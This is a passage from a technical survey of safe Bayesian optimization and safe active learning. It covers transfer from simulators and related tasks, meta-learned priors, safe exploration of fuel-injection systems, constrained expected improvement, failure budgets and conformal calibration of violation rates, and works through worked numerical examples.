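In their experiments, Lübsen and colleagues set λ to zero. They argue that the theorem's bound covers all tasks at once, while only the real machine needs protection. This is a good reason to expect a tighter bound, but it doesn't prove that the second term can be dropped. The correlation ρ determines how far the simulator shifts the machine's predicted mean, which rises from 0.75 to 1.43 in the table as ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The second term covers this shift. The theorem also applies to the data at one step, whereas a run recomputes the range after every trial.

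The test problem was a model of the laser system that synchronizes the European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany. The method tuned controllers for chains of two and five lasers. A simulation stood in for the real machine as the main task, and the two supporting simulators had randomly altered disturbance models. For every trial on the main task, the method ran 15 on the supporting simulators, where it could try unsafe settings. With five lasers and model errors of up to 10%, it found better solutions in fewer main-task trials than a SafeOpt-like algorithm and a line search. Less accurate simulators slowed the search, but it still found the optimum.

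These results concern speed and solution quality. The team had also adjusted the model's other parameters until the search without simulators was safe, which isn't possible on a machine that must not fail.

### Crossing a gap with another task's data

Outside data can save trials and also help a search find safe regions cut off from the seed, as in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) first prove a limit on how far a search can get without such data. Under a kernel whose correlations fade with distance, a GP can assign only a limited probability of safety to a setting far from all readings, however the algorithm selects its trials. In their example, with 10 readings, a noise variance of 0.01 and a Matérn kernel with a length-scale of 0.126, the search can't certify any setting more than 0.56 away from its data, and the second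 safe region lies more than 0.7 away. By the same formula, 60 readings would extend the limit only to about 0.68.

With data from a related source task, the GP can have a high lower bound in the second region before any trial there. Li and colleagues tested this on synthetic functions with several safe regions, using 100 to 250 source readings. On average, the searches with source data visited 1.8 regions on one-parameter functions, 2.8 on two-parameter functions and 2 on the standard Branin test function, compared with 1.0, 1.3 and 1.0 for the single-task search.

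These tests used only functions for which every safe region of the target had a safe counterpart in the source, so the results show only how much transfer helps when the tasks agree. The algorithm also has to learn the correlation between tasks from the region it has already explored and then apply it everywhere. If the source matches the machine around the seed but differs from it beyond the gap, the learned correlation would be high and the algorithm would classify unsafe settings as safe. GoSafe, by contrast, monitors the machine as it enters a new region and can interrupt the trial.

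Li and colleagues compared two ways of linking the tasks. The more flexible model learns several correlations. The simpler one, which Alonso Marco and others had used to combine simulations with physical experiments, treats the target as the source plus a separate difference:

f(x) = g(x) + e(x)

where e has its own kernel. If the source value is 1.5 and e has a standard deviation of 0.5, the lower bound is 0.5. An engineer can judge the size of e more easily than a correlation.

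The simpler model also did better on recorded data from two related engines, with 13 inputs, 500 source readings and a limit on temperature. It covered the safe settings with far fewer trials than the single-task search. The flexible model was overconfident about safety at first, probably because it had more parameters to learn and overfitted, and its false certificates declined only after a refit at 100 trials. However, the simpler model can't represent two unrelated tasks, because it always adds the source function to its prediction. If the tasks are unrelated, its safety depends on a kernel for e wide enough to absorb the whole mismatch.

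All these searches allowed a risk of about 2.3% for each setting they certified as safe, so they don't guarantee safety over a whole run, even with a perfect model.

### Sharing data between network areas

In a mobile network, one trial of an antenna setting can take a day. CoSBO, the algorithm in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, therefore starts each search with data from a similar area. A new antenna has no data on the parameter being tuned, so CoSBO compares areas by their response to another parameter, for which it assumes that estimates exist everywhere. To tune an antenna's tilt, for example, it finds the area whose response to beamwidth correlates most closely with the new area's. It then copies 10 tilt readings from that area into the GP and runs SafeOpt-MC.

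Each copied reading has the correlation coefficient as its context, while the antenna's own readings have a context of 1. The model therefore gives the copied readings less weight, and their influence shrinks as the antenna's own readings arrive.

The tests covered 15 simulated networks, made from five maps and three traffic loads, with 10 starting points each. CoSBO reached the best tilt about seven trials earlier than SafeOpt-MC, which would save a week on a live network. For beamwidth, the two algorithms' results overlapped heavily. When the source areas were the least similar ones, with average correlations of 0.15 for tilt and 0.39 for beamwidth, CoSBO did about as well as SafeOpt-MC.

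The context may discount the copied data much less than the correlation suggests. The listed kernel length-scale is 1. If it also applies to the context, the kernel treats an area with a correlation of 0.68 as if the correlation were exp(−0.32²/2) = 0.95. With the listed prior variance of 0.5, a band multiplier of 2 and the threshold of 0.4, a copied safety value of 0.9 is then enough to certify a setting that nobody has tried on the new antenna. With ρ = 0.68 in the multi-task formula, the lower bound would be −0.42, which is below the threshold. Choosing the highest of several estimated correlations makes the problem worse, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high.

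SafeOpt-MC's guarantee doesn't automatically cover the copied readings, because they come from a different function, and there is no separate proof for them. The paper leaves to future work a minimum correlation below which CoSBO would ignore an area. These gaps may be acceptable where a failure means a day of weak coverage for some users.

### Learning a cautious prior

An engineer who has tuned 20 similar machines can use them to learn what the unknown functions for such machines generally look like, instead of linking the new machine to one of them. This is called meta-learning. *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* (Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues, 2021) describes existing methods as often "grossly overconfident". Its method, F-PACOH, pulls the learned prior towards a plain GP where data are scarce.

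Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, built the safe version, SaMBO. It has three steps:

1. Choose the variance and length-scale of a plain GP from the earlier tasks. For each task, the program fits the GP to the first few readings and checks its confidence intervals on the later ones. It does this for every possible split and for 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%. A 90% interval, for instance, must contain at least 90% of the later readings. Among the choices that pass every check, the program takes the one with the narrowest intervals.
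2. Train neural networks for the GP's mean and kernel on the earlier tasks, with a penalty for departing from the plain GP at randomly chosen settings. With n tasks of T trials each, the weight of the penalty is 1/√n + 1/(nT).
3. Run SafeOpt or GoOSE with the learned prior.

The penalty sensibly makes the prior more cautious when there are fewer earlier tasks. Its weight is 0.158 with 40 tasks of 100 trials each. Doubling the trials per task leaves the weight at 0.158, but doubling the number of tasks lowers it to 0.112. With a single earlier task the weight is above 1, which may be why SaMBO's prior found hardly any new regions in the comparison by Li and colleagues, who gave it only one source task.

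The main test tuned three controller gains on a simulated positioning robot used for inspecting computer chips. The tasks differed in movement size, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres, and the constraint was a limit on vibration frequency. The prior came from 20 tasks with 400 trials each. For two synthetic problems, it came from 40 tasks with 100 or 200 trials each. On all three problems, SaMBO approached the optimum much faster than SafeOpt and GoOSE, which used the plain GP from the first step, and no method made an unsafe trial. On the robot, Rothfuss and colleagues also ran GoOSE with a grid of other variances and length-scales. Every combination that passed the calibration check was safe for 200 trials.

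The speed-up is convincing because the baselines used the same plain GP. The safety evidence is weaker. Each method was run five times on each of at least four new tasks. If there were only four tasks and runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, observing no failures is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with failure on about half of all tasks. The calibration check measures the average share of readings inside the intervals, but safety over a whole run requires the intervals to hold everywhere at once. The earlier data came from safe searches, so they contain no readings from beyond the safety limit, where a sudden deterioration would show.

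The 8,000 earlier trials for the robot are also a drawback. Requiring that much data is reasonable for a manufacturer with records from many machines, but not for a laboratory with one machine.

### Does more prior data make a search safer?

More data from the machine itself should reduce a model's mistakes as long as the model's assumptions hold, but more data from elsewhere can make a search less safe. In the table, even perfect knowledge of the simulator left a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), and only real trials can reduce it or show what ρ is. A wrong ρ does no harm without simulated data, since there is nothing to transfer, but with a great deal of it, a wrong ρ can lead the algorithm to certify settings across the whole search space as safe.

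Each method relies on an assumption about similarity. Lübsen and colleagues assume that the machine and simulators are joint draws from one GP and that the user's prior over correlations is correct. Li and colleagues also assume a joint GP but fit the correlations. CoSBO assumes that areas that respond alike to beamwidth also respond alike to tilt. SaMBO assumes that the new task resembles the earlier ones, for example as another draw from the same random process. Rothfuss and colleagues warn that SaMBO may fail to ensure safety if there is too little data or the tasks differ systematically.

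None of these papers proves whole-run safety without such an assumption, and no method that uses source data to cross a gap could. The earlier argument about two functions that agree up to the gap still applies, because both can have the same source data. Only an assumption that excludes the unsafe function can justify the crossing.

Outside data can still help, without any assumption that their source resembles the real task, if they only influence which certified setting the search tries next. LoSBO allows this because its safety doesn't depend on the GP. A simulator could supply the GP's mean, or SaMBO could supply the whole prior, and a misleading source would waste trials without making any of them unsafe. The search would still need a seed known to be safe on the real machine, and it couldn't cross gaps between safe regions.

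## Safe active learning of system models

SafeOpt and its successors stop trying a setting once it can neither be the best one nor help to certify others, so they leave much of the safe range poorly known. That is a problem for engineers who need to predict what a machine will do anywhere in that range. The designer of an engine controller may need the fuel pressure for every combination of engine speed and pump signal, and some combinations would damage the engine. Safe active learning collects data for such a model while avoiding dangerous inputs. (In machine learning, "active learning" means that the algorithm chooses which data to collect.)

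### The most uncertain safe setting

The method usually has two GPs, one for the quantity f that the engineer wants to predict and one for a safety function g, which is at least zero at safe settings. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) gives the selection rule as

xₙ₊₁ = argmax over x in D of σ(x), subject to P_unsafe(x) ≤ α

Here σ(x) is the standard deviation of the prediction for f, P_unsafe(x) is the model's probability that x is unsafe, and α is the risk the user accepts per trial. With α = 0.023, the rule allows every setting whose predicted g is at least two standard deviations above zero.

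The rule picks the most uncertain setting because a trial there is the most informative. The entropy of a normal distribution, ½ ln(2πe·σ²), rises with σ. In the last row of the six-setting table, SafeOpt stopped although setting 1 still had an interval 0.4 wide. Safe active learning would try setting 1 next and continue until the intervals were narrow throughout the safe set.

With a fixed kernel, a GP's variance doesn't depend on the measured values, so an engineer with no safety constraints could plan every trial in advance. Safety constraints make step-by-step planning necessary because the safety measurements determine which settings the algorithm may try.

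The rule has no separate step for enlarging the safe set, but the set tends to grow anyway because the most uncertain setting often lies at its edge, far from the data. The set may not grow along a parameter that strongly affects g but barely affects f. The model of f is then accurate after a few trials, so the rule rarely varies that parameter, and the engineer never learns how far its safe range extends. *Failure-averse Active Learning for Physics-constrained Systems* addresses this by combining two criteria, one for reducing the variance within the safe region and one for expanding the region.

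### Learning from labels and warnings

*Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2015) presents an early version of the method for systems such as combustion engines and gas turbines. This version uses a GP classifier, which converts the GP's output into a probability that a setting is safe. The algorithm tries the setting with the highest variance among those the classifier expects to be safe.

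According to Kim and colleagues, each trial gives the classifier a label, safe or unsafe, and a safe trial near the boundary also gives a noisy risk value between −1 and 1. Labels are useful when a failure leaves nothing else to measure, for instance because the test bench shut down. But a classifier trained on labels alone would need an unsafe trial to locate the boundary, because safe labels don't show how close it is. The risk value indicates that the boundary is near before an unsafe trial occurs. A later application to a high-pressure fuel supply system dropped the labels and fitted an ordinary GP to the risk values.

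Kim and colleagues also describe an optimizer that differs from this method mainly in how it chooses the next setting. It tries the safe setting with the lowest lower bound on a loss, instead of the one with the highest variance.

Schreiter and colleagues tested their method on an inverted pendulum, where the algorithm explored controllers for holding the pole upright. This is a convenient test because a falling pole does little damage, but the system is much simpler than an engine with many inputs.

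### A bound that trusts the model

Schreiter and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure, which Schreiter (2020), in *Data-efficient and safe learning with Gaussian processes*, describes as holding "under reasonable assumptions". Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of a 2018 paper, give a simple bound of this kind. If the user plans N trials and accepts a failure probability of δ for all of them together, the risk allowed per trial is

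α = δ/N

The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual risks, which is N·α = δ. For 250 trials and δ = 0.05, α is 0.0002, so the predicted g has to be 3.54 standard deviations above zero, and for 2,500 trials it has to be 4.11.

These multipliers are much smaller than the 7.2 from the Chowdhury–Gopalan formula in the earlier example, because the proof assumes more. It assumes that the GP's probabilities for g are correct, meaning that an event given a probability of 1% happens 1% of the time. The user also has to choose N in advance, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds for a run of any length. In return, the user doesn't have to supply the norm bound B.

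Without the division by N, the bound applies only to individual trials. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024), for example, requires a 97.7% probability of safety for each point.

The same paper warns that the real risk per point may be higher than the model indicates, because the algorithm doesn't pick points independently. This shouldn't matter if the GP's probabilities are correct given all the readings so far, since the algorithm chooses points using only those readings. But it matters when the model is overconfident, because the algorithm tends to pick settings at the edge of the allowed region, where a small error in the safety GP is enough to make a trial unsafe.

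Refitting the kernel during the run makes overconfidence more likely, so Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided it. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning* calls refitting the state of the art and reports that it works better than a fixed kernel. Refitting is reasonable for the accuracy of f, but the engineer could still keep a cautious, fixed kernel for g, because the two GPs are separate.

### When a trial is a path

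The fuel pressure in an engine depends on the recent past as well as the current speed and pump signal. Two steady settings can both be safe while a fast change between them causes a dangerous pressure peak. To learn such behaviour, an engineer has to vary the inputs over time and keep the whole path safe.

Zimmer and colleagues include the past in the GP's input. If uₖ is the vector of control inputs at time k, the GP predicts the output from

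xₖ = (uₖ, uₖ₋₁, …, uₖ₋ₘ₊₁)

where m is the number of time steps that matter. A trial is a ramp, a straight path from the current control inputs to a new end point, divided into a few steps. The algorithm only has to choose the end point. It predicts g at every step and allows the ramp if

P(g ≥ 0 at every step) > 1 − α

This is stricter than checking each step separately. If each of five steps has a 2% risk, the ramp's total risk can be anywhere from 2%, when the steps always fail together, to 10%, when they never do. The joint prediction accounts for the correlations between steps, but the probability that the whole ramp is safe has no simple formula, so Zimmer and colleagues estimate it by random sampling.

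The joint uncertainty of the steps of a ramp is a covariance matrix, and Zimmer and colleagues analyse its determinant as the quantity to maximize. For two steps with variance 1, the determinant is 1 if the steps are independent and 0.19 if their correlation is 0.9, while the sum of the variances is 2 in both cases. Maximizing the determinant therefore favours ramps on which each step adds new information.

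Zimmer and colleagues prove that after n ramps with d inputs, the average determinant of the predictions' covariance matrix is at most a constant times ln(n)^(d+1)/n. The corrected theorem compares the chosen ramps only with others that start from the same points. They conclude that predictions become precise on average, but a small determinant doesn't guarantee that. Two steps with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99 have a determinant of 0.02, although neither prediction is precise. With seven inputs, the bound also keeps rising until about 3,000 ramps, so it is uninformative for an ordinary test campaign.

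Checking a path at only a few steps can miss a dip in g between them. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds* therefore defines the risk over the continuous path, as the probability that g reaches zero at any moment. Estimating a risk of 0.0002 to within about 10% by plain random sampling would take about 500,000 simulated paths. The paper instead bounds the risk using the median of g's lowest value on the path, which takes far fewer samples. This works because the lowest value of a GP on a path rarely falls far below its median. If that median is m and the largest standard deviation on the path is s, the risk is at most Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

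*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also requires that the system be able to return to a safe region. In one experiment, the algorithm's only task was to learn the dynamics of a partly unknown pendulum. It visited states where the model was uncertain, but only if it could plan a return path to a region where a known controller keeps the pendulum upright. Planning far ahead slowed exploration at first, because the predicted final state was too uncertain, but gave more information than short plans in the long run.

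The same mathematics applies to machines with several outputs, such as pressure and temperature. A joint GP treats the outputs as correlated, and the determinant measures their joint uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.9, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, one pressure reading lowers the variance of the temperature prediction at the same setting from 1 to 0.26. If the temperature sensor is slow or expensive, the program can learn much of the temperature model from pressure readings. This requires an accurate estimate of the correlation, as in the multi-task models.

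### Mapping a fuel-injection system

Zimmer and colleagues at Bosch applied the method to a high-pressure fuel supply system. The controls were an actuation signal and the engine speed, and the output was the pressure in the fuel rail, which must not exceed 18 megapascals. The GP's seven inputs were the current speed, the three previous speeds and three values of the actuation signal. An expert chose a safe point, and the program started with 25 ramps around it. It then planned 250 more, each with five steps. The team repeated the experiment five times.

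The safety function was

g = 1 − exp((pressure − 18)/λ)

where λ determines how early the value starts to fall. With an invented λ of 2 megapascals, g is 0.98 at a pressure of 10, 0.63 at 16 and 0 at 18. It changes about 55 times as fast at the limit as it does at 10. A kernel fitted to readings from the low-pressure region could therefore make g look much smoother than it is near the limit. As a precaution, Zimmer and colleagues gave the safety GP a prior mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, so an input far from all data has only a 2.3% chance of being safe.

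In a simulated system with four inputs, the active method reduced the model's error faster than a simpler method that draws random ramps and runs the first one that passes a safety test. The active method also covered the safe region sooner and varied less between repetitions. Both methods used the same safety test, so this is a fair test of the selection rule.

The injection experiment is weaker evidence about safety because it allowed a far higher risk per ramp than the theorem would for a run of 250 ramps at δ = 0.05. Zimmer and colleagues also varied α to see how it affects the model's error and the share of unsafe ramps. They describe α as a way to trade exploration speed against safety, depending on how much users trust their system. This is workable on a test bench like theirs, which interrupts a ramp when the pressure passes the limit, but not on a machine that a single violation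 would destroy.

In a thesis on combustion engines, Schillinger contrasts choosing ramps during the measurements with following a predefined plan and fitting the model afterwards. An engineer with a fixed plan learns that a region was uninformative only after using test time on it.

### Level-set estimation learns from both sides

Level-set estimation tries the settings whose side of the threshold is most uncertain, and about half of those will probably lie on the wrong side. Bottero and colleagues list a 2013 level-set method by Alkis Gotovos and others among those for problems where the search may violate the constraint. Gotovos also co-wrote the SafeOpt paper two years later.

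Vořechovský uses a similar rule to estimate how likely a system is to fail, using the ratio σ(x)/|μ(x)| to guide the choice of the next point. In the earlier one-trial example, this ratio is 0.22 at x = 0, 0.45 at x = 0.5 and 0.99 at x = 1, but far higher at x = 3, where the mean is almost exactly at the threshold. The rule would try x = 3, which has a 49% chance of being unsafe. Safe active learning with α = 0.023 may try only two of these four settings, and would choose x = 0.5, the more uncertain of the two.

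The safety requirement slows the search more when the user knows the slope of g less accurately. Suppose one parameter has a single boundary, measurements are noise-free and g falls towards the boundary at a constant rate. A search that is allowed to cross the boundary can halve the remaining interval with every trial, so ten trials locate the boundary about 1,000 times more precisely, and on average five of them are unsafe. A safe search with a Lipschitz constant of twice the true slope also halves the remaining distance with each trial. If the constant is ten times the true slope, each trial removes only a tenth of the distance, and the same precision takes 66 trials.

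Noise slows safe learning further because the margin to be measured shrinks as the search nears the boundary. If unsafe settings only crash a simulation, level-set estimation is the better choice because safe active learning would waste trials.

### When to learn the model first

A model is useful when the objective may change or when many decisions depend on the same behaviour. An engine calibrator needs good settings for every speed and load, and may later have to meet a new emissions limit. If the model covers the relevant outputs, the calibrator can search it instead of running a new safe search on the engine each time. If the model's error is at most e everywhere in the safe set, the setting with the best predicted value in that set is at most 2e worse than the true best.

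*ActSafe* (2024) presents an algorithm for learning agents that explores without a task and considers only policies that are safe even under a pessimistic reading of its model. On a simulated pendulum, the agent incurred no safety cost while learning, then used the learned model to perform well on a swing-up task without further training. A version that relied on the model's mean prediction violated the constraints during learning, as did an exploration method without safety constraints.

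Learning a model of the whole parameter space is wasteful if the engineer needs only one optimum under fixed conditions. If each parameter ranges over ten length-scales, covering the space takes on the order of 100 trials with two parameters and 10,000 with four, while an optimizer needs accuracy only along its path and near the best setting. This objection led Turchetta and colleagues to develop GoOSE. StageOpt is a compromise because its first stage learns the safety functions but not the objective.

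*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) goes further and explores only when safety requires it. Its safety filter allows an action only if the GP's lower bound satisfies a condition that keeps the system in the safe region. When the model is so uncertain that no action passes, the algorithm uses the upper bound to choose an informative action. That action is not certified safe, so the algorithm has to learn enough to recover before the system reaches the boundary. This could save many trials on a machine that drifts slowly towards danger, but if the machine can fail within a single step, the engineer should learn the model beforehand.

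Learning a model first still requires a safe seed. Unless data from a related task extend the search, as in the work of Li and colleagues, the model can be trusted only in the region that the search could certify as safe from that seed, and a controller designed with the model should stay in that region.

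## Constrained optimization and budgets for unsafe trials

Whole-run safety requires extra trials, a safe seed and assumptions that are hard to check. If a failure wastes only a few minutes, an engineer may prefer to accept some unsafe trials and finish sooner. Several kinds of method allow this, and they differ in what they limit. The table shows how many unsafe trials each limit permits in a run of 100, if the method's guarantee holds.

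| What the method limits | Example | Unsafe trials permitted in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | The reported setting must be safe | Any number |
| The risk of each trial | 10% per trial | 10 on average |
| The number of failures | At most 3 | 3 |
| The total size of the violations | At most 1 unit | Any number, if each is small |
| The share of unsafe trials | At most 10% | 10 |
| The risk that any trial is unsafe | 10% for the whole run | None in at least 90% of runs |

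### Expected improvement times the probability of feasibility

Constrained Bayesian optimization requires only the final answer to satisfy the constraints. It usually models the objective and each constraint with a separate GP. Its best-known selection rule is constrained expected improvement, which Jing and colleagues trace to a 2014 paper by Gardner and others. Sui and colleagues used a version that Gelbart and others published the same year.

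The rule multiplies two numbers. Expected improvement (EI) is the average amount by which a trial at x would beat f⁺, the best feasible value so far, with a worse result counting as zero:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − f⁺)·Φ(z) + σ(x)·φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − f⁺)/σ(x)

Here φ and Φ are the density and the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability of feasibility (PF) is the chance that x clears the threshold h, according to the GP for the safety function g:

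PF(x) = Φ((μ_g(x) − h)/σ_g(x))

The next trial goes to the setting with the largest EI(x)·PF(x). With several independent constraints, the rule multiplies EI by the probability for each one. Suppose f⁺ = 1 and the algorithm has to choose between two settings:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted objective (mean ± standard deviation) | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1.2 ± 0.5 |
| Expected improvement | 0.04 | 0.32 |
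| Predicted margin above the threshold | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Probability of feasibility | 99.9% | 60% |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The rule selects B, although B has a 40% chance of being unsafe, and would still select it if that chance were 87%. If the trial is unsafe, the GP for g lowers the probability of feasibility around B, which helps the search find the boundary.

In 2018, Sui and colleagues listed constrained expected improvement among the algorithms without theoretical guarantees. Jing and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that it converges at a sublinear rate, but a convergence rate doesn't limit the number of unsafe trials.

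### From one safe trial to a hundred

A user can limit the risk by allowing only settings whose probability of feasibility is at least 0.9. A run of 100 trials can still have up to ten unsafe trials on average. If the trials are independent, the chance of having none can be as low as 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Neighbouring settings tend to be safe or unsafe together, which makes a run with no unsafe trials more likely than this, but still far from assured.

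To keep the failure probability for the whole run of 100 trials below 0.1, the user can split it evenly, as in safe active learning, and allow each trial a risk of 0.001. The predicted margin then has to be at least 3.09 standard deviations, instead of the 1.28 required for a risk of 0.1 per trial. For a setting whose safety value has a standard deviation of 0.2, the required margin rises from 0.26 to 0.62.

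This split made constrained expected improvement miss the optimum when Sui and colleagues compared it with SafeOpt and StageOpt. They left the method out of their other comparisons.

The paper illustrates SafeOpt and StageOpt with bands of two standard deviations, which correspond to a risk of 2.3% per trial. If the comparison used the same bands, constrained expected improvement had to meet a much stricter standard than its competitors.

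Splitting the allowed risk evenly across trials is also wasteful. If the algorithm tries the same setting ten times, the split counts the risk ten times, although a single unknown value decides whether all ten trials are safe. SafeOpt avoids this overcounting because its confidence band covers all settings and rounds at once. The comparison shows that limiting risk trial by trial is an inefficient way to keep a whole run safe, but it provides little evidence about how well constrained expected improvement works where failures are acceptable.

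### When the outcome itself has to be safe

With noisy outcomes, a patient can suffer a toxic reaction to a dose that is safe on average, which is why *Safety by Design* applies its limit τ to the actual cost. In its model, the dose scales both the average cost and the noise:

cost = g(a)·(c(X) + noise)

Here a is the dose, X describes the patient, c(X) is the unknown average cost at full dose, and g is a known function that rises from 0 to 1. The actual cost stays within τ with probability at least 1 − δ if

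g(a)·(c(X) + κ·√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where κ is the scale of the noise. Suppose g(a) = a, c(X) = 0.5, κ = 0.2, τ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05. A limit on the average cost would allow a dose of 0.8, at which about half of all patients would exceed τ if the noise is symmetric. The limit on the actual cost allows a dose of 0.40. Splitting the 5% over 100 patients, so that it covers the whole group, lowers the dose only to 0.31, because δ enters through a logarithm.

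The algorithm doesn't know c(X) or the reward, so it uses the highest value of each that is consistent with its data. Using a high estimate of the reward encourages larger doses where they might help. With linear models, its cumulative regret grows roughly like √T, measured against a policy that knows the true model but must obey the same limit.

In the experiments, the algorithm's cost exceeded τ in 0.02% of rounds at each of ten values of τ. A competing algorithm, designed to limit only the average cost, exceeded τ in 13.2% to 23.9% of rounds. Even the stricter algorithm doesn't provide whole-run safety, since 0.02% of the 10,000 rounds in a synthetic run is two violations.

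### Budgets for failures

Some users can tolerate a few failures, and allowing even a few can greatly speed up a search. Suppose a parameter is safe up to an unknown point and unsafe beyond it, and each trial shows only whether the setting was safe. With one allowed failure, ten trials can locate the boundary on a grid of 10 settings, because the search has to move up one step at a time. With two allowed failures, ten trials are enough for 55 settings, and with three, 175. With no limit on failures, they are enough for 1,023. If no failures are allowed and nothing is known about how fast safety changes, the search can't leave the seed.

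A simple rule sets the allowed risk of each trial to the number of failures left in the budget divided by the number of trials left. With a budget of three failures in 30 trials, the first trial may have a risk of up to 10%. If two of the first ten trials fail, one failure remains for 20 trials and the allowed risk drops to 5%. After the third failure, the algorithm may try only the seed. This limits the total to three failures even if the GP is wrong, as long as the seed is safe.

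Counting failures treats a motor that runs one degree too hot like one that catches fire. Violation-aware methods instead limit the total size of the violations, so that many small ones may be acceptable where one large one isn't. A GP can predict the size of a violation with a formula much like the one for expected improvement:

expected violation = σ·φ(m/σ) − m·Φ(−m/σ)

where m is the predicted margin above the threshold and σ its standard deviation. For setting B, with a margin of 0.1 ± 0.4, the expected violation is 0.11. A setting with a margin of 0.01 ± 0.04 is just as likely to be unsafe, but its expected violation is only 0.011.

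A budget on the total size of violations is harder to enforce than a budget on their number. Each failure adds one to the count, so the algorithm can stop before exceeding the budget. But a single trial can exceed a whole size budget if the violation is much larger than the GP predicted. The user therefore also needs a physical limit on how bad one trial can be, such as a fuse or an emergency stop.

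Conservative bandits use another kind of budget, in which the total reward must never fall below a fixed share of what an existing policy would have earned. Suppose the existing policy earns 10 per round and the learner must keep at least 90% of that. After 20 rounds with the existing policy, the learner has earned 200, enough to cover two rounds with no reward (the minimum after 22 rounds is 198) but not a third. Rounds that earn more than 10 build up this reserve faster. The rule suits a shop that tests prices, because good days make up for bad ones, but it would not suit a hospital, where one patient's recovery doesn't make up for harm to another.

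### Setting the violation rate by conformal calibration

All the limits on risk so far rely on the GP's predictions. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* presents SAFE-BOCP, which limits the share of unsafe trials without needing a correct kernel. Online conformal prediction adjusts the width of an interval according to how often earlier intervals were wrong. SAFE-BOCP adjusts the band multiplier β in this way and otherwise runs SafeOpt, using only the GP's lower bound to certify settings as safe.

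The user chooses the number of trials T, the largest acceptable share α of unsafe trials, and a step size η. The algorithm keeps a running score s, which starts at some s₁ below 1. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute β = Φ⁻¹((s + 1)/2), where s counts as 0 if it is negative and as 1 if it is larger than 1. At s = 1 the multiplier is infinite, and the safe set contains only the seed.
2. Choose a setting with SafeOpt's rule and try it.
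3. Add η·(1 − a) to the score if the trial was unsafe, and subtract η·a if it was safe.

The number a is slightly smaller than α:

a = (T·α − 1 − (1 − s₁)/η)/(T − 1)

An unsafe trial thus raises β, which widens the band and shrinks the safe set, while a safe trial does the opposite. With T = 100, α = 0.1, η = 2 and s₁ = 0.9, a is 0.09, so each safe trial lowers the score by 0.18 and each unsafe one raises it by 1.82. The table shows a run in which the sixth trial is unsafe.

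| Trial | Score before the trial | β | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.64 | Safe |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.74 | Safe |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.22 | Safe |
| 6 | Just below 0 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 7 | 1.82 | Infinite (seed only) | Safe |
| 11 | 1.09 | Infinite (seed only) | Safe |
| 12 | 0.91 | 1.70 | |

The proof needs only a few lines. A score of 1 or more restricts the algorithm to the seed, which is safe, so the next trial lowers the score. The score can therefore never exceed 1 + η·(1 − a), the value after an unsafe trial that began just below 1. Adding up all the changes to the score gives

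share of unsafe trials = a + (final score − s₁)/(η·T)

Substituting the highest possible score makes the right-hand side equal to α. This argument doesn't use the GP, so the limit holds even if the kernel is completely wrong, provided that the seed is safe and the safety readings have no noise.

### What the conformal limit leaves open

The limit applies to the average over the run, so individual trials can carry a high risk. The sixth trial in the table used β = 0, so its safe set contained every setting whose predicted mean clears the threshold. A setting at the edge of that set has a 50% chance of being unsafe even if the GP model is correct. The algorithm also keeps loosening the band after safe trials, so if the search space contains unsafe settings, it will probably try one eventually.

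It also can't guarantee a run with no unsafe trials. The theorem is stated for any α > 0, but its proof requires a ≥ 0, so T·α must be at least 1 + (1 − s₁)/η. The limit is therefore always more than one unsafe trial, and for a run of 100 trials, no choice of η brings it down to 1%.

The limit also doesn't depend on the size of the violations or on whether the search finds a good setting. A poor kernel can lead to repeated unsafe trials, each followed by a return to the seed, which lasted five trials in the table.

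A second version handles noisy safety readings. It counts a trial as unsafe unless the reading clears the threshold by ω noise standard deviations, with ω = Φ⁻¹((1 − δ)^(1/T)). For 100 trials and δ = 0.1, ω is about 3.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of truly unsafe trials is at most α. This version assumes normal noise with a known standard deviation. It also needs a seed well above the threshold, because readings from a barely safe seed would almost always count as unsafe. The score would then keep rising, and the search would stay at the seed for the rest of the run.

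The first experiments used a synthetic function of one parameter, with 25 trials per run and a 10% limit on unsafe trials. With the correct kernel and norm bound, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials and reached about 85% of the best possible value, while SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5%, so allowing unsafe trials brought no gain. With a length-scale three times too long, SafeOpt made unsafe trials, while SAFE-BOCP kept its unsafe trials below the 10% limit and reached about 87.5% of the best possible value.

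SAFE-BOCP also kept to its limits in the film test where SafeOpt recommended films below the threshold. On a simulated chemical reactor with two parameters, the version for noisy readings met its target at every noise level. SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large, because its formula then gives a larger multiplier. These results support the main claim that the limit holds even when the model is wrong.

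### Comparing with a treatment the patient didn't receive

In a clinical trial, a new drug may be acceptable only if the patient does about as well on it as on the standard treatment. But each patient receives only one of the two, so the safety value is never fully observed. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) combines SAFE-BOCP with an estimate of the missing outcome.

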